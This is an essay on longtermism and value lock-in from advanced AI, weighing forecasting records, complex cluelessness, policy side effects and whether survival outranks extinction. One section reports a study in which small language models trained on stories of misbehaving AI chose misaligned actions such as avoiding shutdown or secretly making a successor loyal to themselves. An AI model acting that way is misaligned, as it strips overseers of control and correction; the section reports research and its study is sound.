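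A lock-in point would not be a slow, familiar change, so the closest comparison in the study is nuclear war, which had not happened since 1945. In 1997, the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters at 13%. No attack came, so the experts scored better. If one had, their average score across the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions can therefore be seriously wrong about a rare event without anyone noticing until it happens.

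The forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war over 100 years. The experts said 40% on average and the non-experts 42%, so trusting the experts more because of their record would barely change the long-range estimate.

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The study also found that most forecasters who began with a five-year estimate of 10% or more raised it by less than this formula requires. If the risk of lock-in stays constant, people who start with a reasonable near-term estimate may therefore underestimate how likely it is this century. Averaging many people's forecasts reduced errors, especially at 25 years, but it would not correct a mistake that they all shared.

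### When technologies arrive

Advanced AI is a technology, so forecasts of inventions may be a better guide than forecasts of borders. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half of the forecasts were judged good and timely, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct.

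Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, and so were forecasts that used quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the reason was not clear from the data.

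New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a defence report that drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Analysts judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. They excluded vague forecasts, so the results are weak evidence about the loose predictions people often make about AI. The analysts found that six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guessing, but the reviewer at Open Philanthropy is not convinced by how they modelled a random guess. A statement such as "this device will exist by 1995" has no obvious chance rate, unlike a question with three possible answers.

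Open Philanthropy studied past forecasts of ten years or more but could learn very little from them. Most forecasters had given no probabilities, and many had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their answers. Other forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that passes IQ tests but can do nothing else. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, however, can be checked against measurements.

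David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss much longer horizons in their chapter "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?" According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, a response on the EA Forum, they count nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data among the obstacles to forecasting decades or centuries ahead. The lock-in argument is meant to avoid forecasts of centuries, so these obstacles are a problem for it only if they are already severe over the decades before a lock-in point.

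Together, the studies modestly support the arrival premise. Measured trends in computing are among the better bases for a technology forecast, and an error of a few years in the date doesn't matter much when forecasting whether something will arrive within a few decades.

### What a forecast of AI is a forecast of

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's future for experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that both groups estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, and made dozens of related forecasts over shorter periods. The shorter-range forecasts can be scored while the longer ones remain open. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts were made before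 most people had used a system of that kind.

People who give different dates for advanced AI may also have different events in mind. Finnveden and colleagues reserve the term AGI for AI that matches any human at every task. Someone else may use it for a system that passes a fixed set of exams. A forecaster could consistently expect these two events to happen 20 years apart, so we can't compare two forecasters' dates until we know which event each of them means.

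Neither event is a lock-in point, because a system could meet the more demanding definition while many rival countries and companies shared control of the technology and nothing became permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance of AGI within 30 years. If it arrives, there is a 40% chance that one group, human or AI, gains lasting dominance, and if that happens, a 50% chance that the group fixes its values for good. The chance of this kind of lock-in is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%. If we became certain that AGI would arrive within 30 years, the figure would rise only to 20%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about politics, which is hard to predict from trends in computing.

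Knowing when AGI will arrive is also not enough to know who will be in charge then. Open Philanthropy says, for example, that probably no one can predict better than chance which party will hold a legislative majority two elections from now. Tetlock and colleagues think it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead. Suppose a law would put the most capable AI systems under the president's control. Someone might know that such systems will exist in 15 years and still have no idea whose values the law would help to preserve.

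These gaps matter less for the arrival premise than they may seem to. If a policy is beneficial no matter when the lock-in point comes, a poor forecast of the timing affects only the estimate of how much the policy is worth. Arrival is therefore the least sensitive of the four premises to forecasting errors.

Whether a policy helps or harms can depend on when lock-in happens. For example, the law on presidential control might raise the chance of the better outcome by one percentage point if lock-in came during the current president's term, but lower it by one point if lock-in came later. The law would then be good in expectation if an early lock-in were more likely than a late one, and bad if it were less likely. Someone who could say only that the chance of an early lock-in was between 40% and 60% would not know whether the law was good or bad. Policies that work the same way under any government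 avoid this problem.

### A century of novelty in ten years

DiGiovanni argues that even accurate dates for lock-in would not make its consequences easy to forecast. In his view, the difficulty depends on how many different paths events could take and how unfamiliar those paths are, and only indirectly on the number of years. AI may speed up technological change so much that lock-in comes within five or ten years. In that case, he thinks, we are as unaware of what will matter as altruists in 1900 would have been of what would matter a century later.

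We can trust an everyday forecast, such as "this sandwich won't kill me", because we understand what is involved or have a long record of success with similar problems. DiGiovanni thinks we have neither the understanding nor the record to forecast how superintelligence will develop or how an AI-run civilisation would change its values.

The forecasting studies partly support him. Over the same 25 years, errors about borders grew much faster than errors about nuclear weapons, and Kahn and Wiener did far better on computing than on other technologies. So how far ahead a forecast looks is a poor measure of its difficulty when comparing different subjects. But within each subject, longer forecasts were still harder, and none of these studies measured novelty directly.

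How much his objection weakens the lock-in argument depends on when the important choices are made. Suppose change continues at its ordinary pace for eight years, and AI then makes it 50 times as fast for two years. The decade would contain 8 + 2 × 50, or 108, years' worth of change, and a forecast about the end of the decade would have to cover all of it. But if the lasting outcome depends mainly on which governments and companies control the systems when the acceleration begins, the forecast has to cover only the first eight years.

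Supporters of the lock-in argument can't assume that the important choices come early. Finnveden and colleagues think a group might become certain of its values only gradually, and MacAskill describes leaders who use each secure period to prepare for a longer one. In either case, much of what decides the outcome could happen during the acceleration. Early choices might still affect the outcome, but a forecaster would have to show that they do.

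### Have new considerations kept appearing?

DiGiovanni also appeals to history. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They probably wouldn't have considered helping science develop sooner. DiGiovanni thinks we are in a similar position, and he gives recent examples of considerations that changed altruists' minds.

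One commenter on the EA Forum was not persuaded by these examples. He remembered people discussing several of the supposedly new considerations many years ago, so he thought they had misjudged a risk they already knew about. He also thought most discussion among effective altruists today was a more precise version of what they were saying in 2016. If he is right, the list of important considerations may be growing slowly, and a forecast over a decade may miss few of them.

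DiGiovanni replied that people had known of those risks only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't worked out specifically how things could go wrong. This is a reasonable reading of some cases, but it makes the historical claim harder to test, since almost any mistake can be described as a failure to imagine the details.

Another commenter said that the movement was too young to provide a good example, and suggested gunpowder instead. The people who developed it were looking for a way to live forever and presumably had no idea that their work would lead to guns. The example shows that people can completely miss an important effect, but that effect took centuries to develop. The example supports DiGiovanni's view of the next decade only if he is right that AI could compress a comparable amount of change into those ten years.

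### What the superforecasters' record can show

Lewis defends precise estimates by appealing to the record of geopolitical forecasters, who don't list every path that events could take. If they can beat chance without a full account of the causes, perhaps a good forecaster can do the same for the events leading up to a lock-in point.

Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which most questions covered one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often as they would be by chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance that far ahead. They were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead, according to data that Open Philanthropy reports. The reviewer thinks this fits with a slow decline in accuracy over longer horizons, but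 the tournament did not test those horizons.

DiGiovanni accepts that the record is impressive and that it should raise our opinion of what intuition can do. But he argues that questions such as how long the war in Ukraine will last depend on people and social forces that forecasters already know something about, and that most surprises resemble things they have seen before. He contrasts these questions with whether a campaign for AI regulation is more likely to cause or prevent a lock-in of bad values. That depends on how a new kind of intelligence develops, and we may be missing whole types of causes that would change the answer.

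He also points out that superforecasters' estimates of the risks from AI differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. He would expect them to agree more closely if they could take all the important causes into account. Their disagreement is good evidence that, despite their skill, they have not settled how large the risk is. It is weaker evidence that they can't tell which policies would reduce it, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% can agree that a particular measure would lower it.

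Defenders of forecasting can argue that ignoring the record completely would be as dogmatic as trusting it completely. Tetlock and colleagues describe a version of this reply, in which giving the best forecasters no weight means being certain that some break with the past has made their experience worthless. Nobody has shown that advanced AI will be such a complete break. Governments will still negotiate and companies will still compete for money, at least until the lock-in point, and forecasters have long experience with both.

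But DiGiovanni can give the record some weight, because his doubt is whether we can use it to estimate the value of large-scale consequences precisely enough to compare two policies. Good forecasters' probabilities seem to be accurate to a few decimal places in familiar domains, he says, but that does not show how precise anyone can be in unfamiliar ones. How much precision we need depends on how evenly the evidence is balanced. In the earlier example, an act had a sure benefit of 1 unit and would also cause a gain or a loss of a million units. If a forecaster could establish that the chance of a gain was between 50.9% and 51.1%, the act would be clearly worth doing. If she established an equally narrow range of 49.9% to 50.1%, the act's expected value would run from −1,999 to +2,001, and she could not tell whether it was worth doing.

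A commenter on the EA Forum asked DiGiovanni whether a good theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies would make a difference. DiGiovanni suspected that we would still be clueless, though he found it hard to say without knowing what the theory would look like. He thinks that enough information and reasoning could remove the problem in principle, and that advanced AI might help. But even if AI made forecasts over a few years much more accurate, he sees no reason to expect that success to carry over to the far future with the precision we need.

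Supporters of a policy can make forecasting easier by splitting the problem into smaller questions. They can ask forecasters whether a bill on AI safety will pass, whether companies will obey it and whether other countries will copy it. These questions could have answers within a few years, so people could score the forecasts. The supporters would still have to estimate how much obeying the law changes the chance of a good lock-in, and forecasters have no past lock-ins to test that estimate against.

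## Can a policy push reliably towards the intended outcome?

Even if a lock-in point is coming and its result will last, we need a policy that shifts the odds towards the better outcome, and some assurance that it won't shift them the other way. This is the steering premise. Greaves and MacAskill believe such policies exist, but they treat this as an empirical question. The main reason for doubt is that policies have side effects, and a side effect on a lock-in point would last as long as the intended effect.

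### Rocks and scratched noses

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, distinguishes causes by how easily a change in circumstances would break the link to their effects. If Suzy throws a large rock at a glass bottle and it shatters, the link is insensitive, because the bottle would also have shattered if she had thrown a moment later or worn a different blouse. Now suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depended on her scratching, but this link is sensitive, because it would not have held if Billy had stayed at home or had never made the promise. Sensitivity is a matter of degree. Woodward took the basic idea from the philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis who defends precise credences).

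Friederich uses this distinction to explain why some cluelessness is harmless. If helping an old lady across the road leads to the birth of a boy called Max, it does so only because countless other things happened that day exactly as they did. Cluelessness about such sensitive links is simple. Complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive links, because we have a systematic reason to fear a side effect only if we have at least a rough idea of how it would come about and it would do so in a fairly wide range of circumstances.

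The match is not perfect. Friederich imagines Alice hurrying to catch a boat when she reaches an unmarked fork in the road, with no clue which way the harbour lies. Whatever else happens that day, her choice of road decides whether she catches the boat, so the link is insensitive. But her cluelessness is simple, because nothing favours either road. It would become complex if she met two travellers who disagreed about the way and she couldn't tell which to trust.

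Friederich thinks near-term charity handles the problem fairly well. If a side effect occurs wherever a charity works, researchers can look for it. GiveWell did this for the Against Malaria Foundation, asking whether free nets made mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damaged local markets for nets, led to unequal treatment within communities, or drew skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these effects was likely to outweigh the benefit of the nets. A saved child might also grow up to be a brutal military leader, but Friederich regards that link as so sensitive to circumstances that donors can ignore it.

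This is a good answer to worries about local harm. But it doesn't help Mogensen's donor, who worries about tiny changes in the risk of human extinction, because no study of villages with bednets could detect such changes.

### An insensitive link to the far future

For most of history, people had no reliable way to affect the distant future. Friederich finds it hard to name anything a Pleistocene hunter-gatherer or a medieval peasant could have done to improve human life thousands of years later, even slightly. Lock-in might change this. He compares lock-in to the way evolution in the Pleistocene shaped lasting features of human psychology. If the development of AI fixes a civilisation's values in a similar way, influences on that development have an insensitive link to the far future.

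Friederich mentions in a footnote that people can sometimes make a delicate causal link reliable by controlling the conditions around it, as physicists do in particle accelerators. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would do this on a huge scale to protect the link between its founding goals and the distant future. But nobody has that kind of control before lock-in, so elections, markets and the reactions of rival governments can all affect whether a policy adopted today leads to the intended outcome.

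Greaves suggested in a 2020 lecture that donors troubled by complex cluelessness might do better to choose projects aimed at the far future from the start, such as reducing the risk of extinction or of a locked-in dystopia. Friederich disagrees, though he accepts that such projects may be excellent if extinction risk is unusually high now or if lock-in is coming. A policy that reliably affects a lock-in point in one way will often reliably affect it in other ways too. If some of these effects are good and others bad, and we can't tell how to weigh them, we face complex cluelessness again.

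### Research on cooling the planet

Friederich's main example is research on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Its supporters hope for the following sequence:

1. Research shows whether solar geoengineering is feasible.
2. Policymakers learn that it is an option.
3. Somebody draws up concrete plans.
4. Governments inject aerosols (fine particles) into the stratosphere.
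5. The aerosols reflect some sunlight.
6. The atmosphere is cooler than it would have been.

If each step had an 80% chance of leading to the next, the research would lead to cooling about a third of the time. If a step fails and nothing else happens, the research is wasted but does no harm. A long chain of steps therefore reduces the expected benefit but can't make it negative.

The harm comes from the steps' side effects. Once policymakers see solar geoengineering as a real option, they may try less hard to cut emissions. This could happen at step 2, so governments might relax their plans and then never use the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme raises the chance of deployment by 10 percentage points, and that deployment would lower temperatures by 1°C. The expected cooling is 0.1°C. The programme would still lower the expected temperature if weaker efforts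 on emissions added 0.05°C of warming, but would raise it if they added 0.15°C.

The aerosols would also change rainfall. A full assessment has to add up the effects of temperature and rainfall on people and ecosystems, which Friederich considers extremely difficult. Researchers also can't study the side effects as GiveWell did, because the technology has no past record. Even a small trial might cause one of the side effects it was meant to measure, by weakening governments' resolve to phase out emissions.

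He gives several shorter examples of how an attempt to reduce a catastrophic risk might backfire:

- Cutting stockpiles of nuclear weapons can reduce a country's ability to retaliate, which makes a first strike against it more attractive.
- Scientists who enhance pathogens to prepare for pandemics may cause a laboratory outbreak or help somebody build a biological weapon.
- A safety-minded company that races to stay ahead of careless rivals may bring advanced AI about before anyone knows how to align it.
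- Publicity about a neglected danger may tell malicious people about a weapon they had not considered.

Even a policy as familiar as replacing fossil fuels with wind and solar power has this problem. Subsidies or mandates that exclude nuclear power and carbon capture may be popular and cut emissions quickly, but they may make it very expensive to eliminate emissions entirely.

Friederich describes ways these policies could do harm, but he doesn't show that the harm exceeded the benefit in any actual case. His examples are good evidence that we can't infer from a policy's aim whether it will do more good than harm. To show that we don't know whether it will, a critic also has to argue that the harmful effect might be about as strong as the helpful one. Friederich does argue that this comparison is very hard to make for geoengineering. The nuclear example would need similar support, such as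 evidence about how strongly the size of an arsenal affects the temptation to strike first.

### Persistence makes both ends larger

Let *V* be the difference in value between a good lock-in and a bad one. Suppose a policy's intended effect raises the chance of the good one by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and its side effects lower that chance by 0 to 0.2 points. The policy then changes the chance by between −0.1 and +0.2 points, so its long-run expected value is between −0.001*V* and +0.002*V*.

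A longer-lasting lock-in raises *V*. If the good outcome is worth 1 unit a year more than the bad one, *V* is the average number of years the difference lasts. The last column of the table adds a guaranteed near-term benefit of 15 units.

| Average duration of the difference | Long-run expected value | With the near-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | −1 to +2 | +14 to +17 |
| 10,000 years | −10 to +20 | +5 to +35 |
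| 1 million years | −1,000 to +2,000 | −985 to +2,015 |
| 1 billion years | −1 million to +2 million | −999,985 to +2,000,015 |

Persistence keeps the effect from fading, but it multiplies the possible loss as well as the possible gain. With the near-term benefit included, the policy is clearly worth adopting if the difference lasts 10,000 years. If it lasts more than 15,000 years, the possible long-run loss exceeds 15 units, and the policy's overall effect could be either good or bad. Stronger evidence that the difference will last can therefore make the policy harder to justify.

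Someone who gives equal weight to every figure in the range will put the change at +0.05 points, so the policy will look better to her as *V* grows. People with imprecise credences will object that the evidence gives no reason to weight the figures equally. But they would agree that the policy gets better as *V* grows if the side effects could lower the chance by no more than 0.05 points. The overall change would then be between +0.05 and +0.2 points, and a longer lock-in would make the policy better at both ends of that range. So the range can be wide, as long as it does not include zero.

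### Have well-meant plans reversed before?

DiGiovanni appeals to past reversals to suggest that the range is wider than we realise. The argument's strength depends on whether those reversals really happened.

Greaves and MacAskill's imaginary medieval longtermists miss an opportunity by neglecting science and do harm by spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that failing to think of the best option doesn't make it irrational to assess the options we have thought of. Their argument also needs only one option with large expected benefits for the far future, even if it isn't the best. These points address the missed opportunity but help less with the harm, since the medieval longtermists would have been wrong about an option they had considered.

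We also don't yet know whether science will be good for humanity in the long run. If it eventually gives people the means to destroy themselves, holding it back in 1300 might have been better for the far future. So the reversal is conjectural, though it is easy to believe that people with medieval ideas would have chosen badly.

DiGiovanni also cites early warnings about advanced AI, which were meant to make it safer but may have helped to start the companies now building it. Greaves and MacAskill's list of people who voiced long-term worries about AI includes Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI. According to *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel.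 Yudkowsky initially wanted to speed up AI and later became known for predicting that it would end in disaster, so some of his influence may have come from his enthusiasm rather than his warnings.

The warnings did influence the laboratories' founders, but the claim that they backfired is a conjecture. It requires that the laboratories started earlier or grew faster because of the warnings, and that this made a bad outcome more likely. Neither is established. The founders also had other motives. Hagey reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation steered Altman towards ambitious technologies, including AI. In an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes, Altman recalled wanting to start an effort to build AGI in 2014, when the idea was so far outside the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him. If he would have gone ahead without the warnings, they mattered less. But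 if hardly anybody else was willing to try, anything that encouraged the few who were may have mattered a great deal. And nobody knows how safe AI would now be if other people had built it later.

### What language models learn from stories about bad AI

Warnings about AI might also have backfired by adding to the text that language models learn from, and researchers can test this directly. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then train it further in how to behave (post-training). The pretraining text includes research papers, news and science fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that has learned to expect this behavior from AI may be more likely to behave that way itself.

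In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters) and varied the amount and content of the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehaved, making up about 1% of its training text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or secretly making a successor loyal to the model.

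Before post-training, an ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time in scenarios like those in the added documents, and a model also trained on those documents chose it 51% of the time. In scenarios drawn from textbooks, both models chose it 40% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate to 31% in the first kind of scenario and 22% in the second. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well lowered the rates to 9% and 6%.

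After post-training, the effect of the stories about bad AI reversed, and the model trained on extra examples of misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that adding such text in some other ways left the model worse after post-training.

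This reversal is established, at least for small models answering multiple-choice questions. Someone who stopped measuring before post-training would have got the direction wrong. But the experiment doesn't settle whether real warnings have made the AI systems people use more or less dangerous. Most of the added documents were unlike a typical warning, since the researchers wrote thousands of them for each scenario.

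### What the past can tell us

None of these cases is an established example of a policy that was meant to improve the far future and made it worse. More examples would help us estimate how often such policies backfire only if someone also counted those that didn't. Suppose a policy does the predicted amount of good when it works and an equal amount of harm when it backfires. At a 20% backfire rate, the expected benefit is 60% of the prediction, while at a 60% rate, the policy is expected to do net harm equal to 20% of the predicted benefit. If we know only that the rate is between 20% and 60%, we can't tell whether to expect net good or net harm.

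Nobody has a list of plans and results from which to calculate how often policies backfire, and people remember striking reversals better than plans that worked. The size of the harm matters too. If a backfire does twice as much harm as a success does good, policies that backfire more than a third of the time are bad in expectation. Past reversals are a reason to expect side effects we haven't noticed, and so to widen the range of outcomes we forecast, but we can't use them to work out how much wider it should be.

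### Is success more likely than failure?

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that money spent on making AI safer is no more likely to make it safer than to make it more dangerous. People who work on a problem usually know something about it. A person trying to put out a fire may spread it, but on the whole we expect fires to do less damage when people fight them.

For the lock-in argument to work, though, success must be likely enough that the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of raising the probability of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 0.2 points. The policy will probably help, but its expected effect is a decrease of 0.02 points.

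Even a small chance of causing a catastrophe could cancel the expected benefit of a policy meant to prevent one. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. At those minimums, the spending lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. The other 99.9% of possible futures contain no such catastrophe, so if the spending caused a catastrophe in about 1 in 100,000 of them, the harm would cancel the benefit. If the starting risk were 10% and the spending still prevented 1% of catastrophes, it would have to cause one in about 1 in 900 of the otherwise safe futures to cancel the benefit.

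A policy can therefore raise a small starting risk by more than it can lower it. But if catastrophes really are that rare, a research grant is also less likely to cause one. Anyone who uses the estimate should still include a figure for the harmful cases.

### Evidence that could fix the direction

One reply to the steering problem is to choose a narrow target, such as the probability of a particular catastrophe. We can study whether a policy makes that catastrophe less likely as we would study any other problem, without tracing everything the policy will ever do. Whether preventing the catastrophe is good for the far future is a separate question.

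We can't observe the probability of an event that has never happened. Researchers have to measure something else, such as laboratory leaks or false alarms in missile warning systems, and then show that it moves with the risk. In Friederich's nuclear example, warheads are easy to count, but a lower count might mean a higher chance of war. To support the reply, we would need evidence linking the measure to the catastrophe itself, including in a crisis, and evidence that the policy doesn't raise some other risk by a similar amount.

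Another reply is that we understand some mechanisms well enough to know the direction of their effects. Finding large asteroids before they hit the Earth is the clearest case. Greaves and MacAskill assume that, with warning, our efforts to deflect an asteroid and prepare for the impact would lower the risk of extinction by only 5% in relative terms. That figure could be badly wrong and detection would still lower the risk, because observing an asteroid does not change its course.

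Governments and companies do change course. In the geoengineering sequence, the step from reflected sunlight to cooler air is mostly physics, but the steps between research and deployment depend on people who respond to the research and to one another. A supporter of a policy that works through politics would need evidence that similar measures had effects in the same direction under different governments and in both calm and tense periods. A single success might have depended on something that won't recur, as Suzy's scratched nose depended on a promise.

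Supporters could still reply that side effects are usually smaller than the effect a policy is designed to have. GiveWell's findings support this in one case, bednets, but GiveWell had years of experience to examine. To apply the reply to other policies, supporters would have to list the side effects and put an upper limit on each. In the earlier example, the listed side effects can't outweigh the intended effect if their limits add up to less than 0.1 percentage points, the lowest estimate of that effect. The list will never be complete, so supporters would also need to allow for side effects they've missed, perhaps by checking how often earlier lists for similar policies left out something important.

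Gathering such evidence may have side effects. Greaves and MacAskill propose that if no direct intervention looks good enough, society could fund research to find one that is, provided that later governments or donors act on the results. This is sensible when the research doesn't change what it studies. But the policy in Friederich's main example was a research programme, and the harm could begin as soon as policymakers heard that it was going well.

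## Do we know which lasting outcome is better?

Reliable steering helps only if the ranking premise is also true, meaning that we know which lasting outcome is better. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can make this comparison over a billion years, even for human extinction, which almost everyone assumes is worse than survival. Over that timescale, the comparison has to include every being whose welfare matters.

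### A peaceful exit and a survivable war

Schwitzgebel tells two stories to show how easily we can reach the opposite verdict. He doesn't recommend acting on either of them.

One argument starts from the fact that we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere, perhaps because technological civilisations soon destroy themselves. Suppose we are almost bound to do so within 10,000 years, in a catastrophe that also ruins the planet for other species. If we peacefully stopped having children now, dolphins and many other animals could continue to thrive. Schwitzgebel assigns invented values of 200 units to a year with both humans and thriving wildlife, 2 to a year with thriving wildlife alone, and 1 to a year on the damaged planet. Over a billion years, continuing until we destroy ourselves is worth about 1 billion units, and dying out now is worth 2 billion.

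Longtermists will answer that we might not destroy ourselves. On the same numbers, staying is better if humanity has a 0.5% chance of lasting the full billion years. But Schwitzgebel adds that if we left, a better species might evolve, perhaps from dolphins or bonobos, that cared more about play and love and less about technology and conquest. If this species would be as valuable as ours and could evolve only if we left peacefully, staying would be better only if humanity's chance of lasting exceeded the other species' chance by about half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely.

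In the other story, a nuclear war teaches humanity to be careful. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but if it doesn't, the survivors cut existential risk from 2% to 1.9% a century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years is then 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. Schwitzgebel adds that it might be best to have the war soon, since weapons will become more destructive.

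The war story is about steering, because it assumes survival is good and raises doubts about how to achieve it. Only the dolphin story casts doubt on the ranking of outcomes. Both stories also depend on finely chosen numbers. The war would have no advantage if the survivors cut the risk only to 1.95% a century, or forgot the lesson after 5,000 years.

Schwitzgebel would welcome this point, since he thinks the longtermists' own stories are no better supported. He follows the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who set equally plausible arguments against each other until he had no reason to prefer either. With trillions of lives at stake, odds of just 50.1% to 49.9% would support longtermism, so he avoids saying that good and bad long-run effects are merely close to equally likely. He suggests treating them as exactly balanced, or else accepting that such calculations are more likely to mislead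 than to help.

Chappell objects in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* that being able to imagine a surprising result doesn't make it as likely as the obvious one. He thinks greater wealth, knowledge and problem-solving ability improve humanity's prospects by default, and that anyone who expects them to do harm needs a special explanation. Schwitzgebel offers one, replying that our greater abilities are plausibly why existential risk is higher now than in the seventeenth century. Chappell accepts this for particular technologies, but not for human development in general.

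Chappell's presumption is a good answer to the war story, since a nuclear war would destroy many of these abilities in exchange for a speculative lesson. It is a weaker answer to the dolphin story. Greater abilities help humans get what they want, but the dolphin story is also about what happens to everyone else.

### If the future is as likely to be bad as good

Kruus takes the doubt about ranking further in *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Estimates of the value of preventing extinction often assume that people will have good lives for 100 million years or more, but forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades. Kruus also cites Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which we can't predict because we can't know now what we will only learn later.

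Kruus argues that if we were entirely ignorant of the far future, there would be an equally plausible dystopia for every utopia. The expected value of humanity's far future would then be zero, and preventing extinction would be worth only the remaining lives of people alive today.

To see what difference this makes, Kruus returns to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's study, in which $250 billion of spending reduces biological risk by 1%. The cost per year of life saved is

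*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the spending, *N* is the expected number of biological catastrophes per century, *L* is the number of life-years lost in each, and *R* is the fraction by which the spending reduces the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set *L* at 10^16. If only the present population counts, *L* is 8 billion people times 50 years, or 4 × 10^11. In the model that originally put the cost at $18 to $50, Kruus now puts it at about $4,500 to $12,600. Across three models with two estimates each, five of the six estimates are above $100, roughly what the best global health charities need to save a year of life.

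The published figures seem to contain an error. They match the formula only if *R* is 0.99, but a 1% reduction means that *R* is 0.01. With that value, the range of $4,500 to $12,600 becomes about $446,000 to $1.25 million, and all six estimates are above $3,000. The correction strengthens the conclusion that this spending would be poor value under total ignorance.

It also changes Kruus's other main result, which covers a milder case where we have some idea whether the future will be good. The possible futures range evenly from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad, and Kruus asks how likely the good half must be for the spending to cost less than $100 per life-year on four of the six estimates. The preprint puts this required probability at 50.1%, which would make the case for preventing extinction very robust. With *R* at 0.01, it rises to about 81%. It then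 falls to about 50.3% if the future holds 10^18 life-years instead of 10^16, so the required probability depends heavily on how large we expect the future to be.

The assumption of total ignorance is the weakest part of the argument. Poor forecasts of events don't show that each utopia has an equally likely dystopia. Most people try to avoid misery, so we have some reason to expect more attempts to build good societies than bad ones. Kruus replies that natural selection can favour painful experiences, that many animals probably suffer more than they enjoy, and that we know little about the welfare of future digital minds. But conflicting reasons like these leave us with complex cluelessness, so the expected value of the far future may have no definite sign, rather than being zero.

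### The same future under different moral views

People who agree on every fact about the future can still disagree about whether it is better than extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival leads to 10 human lives worth +20 each, 100 short-lived digital minds worth +5 each, and 20 farmed animals worth −10 each. Extinction is worth 0.

| Moral view | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| Add up everyone's welfare | +500 |
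| Count only humans | +200 |
| Count humans and animals, but not digital minds | 0 |
| Give bad lives four times the weight | −100 |
| Count a life as good only if it is worth more than +10 | −800 |

The last row is an example of critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from the value of each life before adding up the values. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains that this view has strange consequences for wildlife. Humans have greatly reduced the number of wild animals. If those animals' lives were barely worth living, the loss counts against us when we simply add up everyone's welfare, but in our favour under critical-level utilitarianism. The two views could also differ on a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copies of human minds run on computers and copies that exist for only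 minutes or hours do most of the work.

Many people believe that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. This seems to favour extinction, since some future lives will be miserable and the happy ones can't make up for them. Mogensen argues that it doesn't. Compare three outcomes:

- **A:** one person exists, with a life worth 5.
- **B:** the same person has a life worth 5, and two more people have lives worth 1 each.
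- **C:** the same three people have lives worth 5, −1 and 5.

If adding happy people is neutral, A is not better than B. C is plausibly better than B, because one person gains 4 and another loses only 2. So A is not better than C, even though C adds a miserable life. By similar reasoning, adding happy people can also cancel out something good. Someone with this view may therefore be unable to say whether extinction or survival is better, even if she thinks humanity is worth preserving for other reasons.

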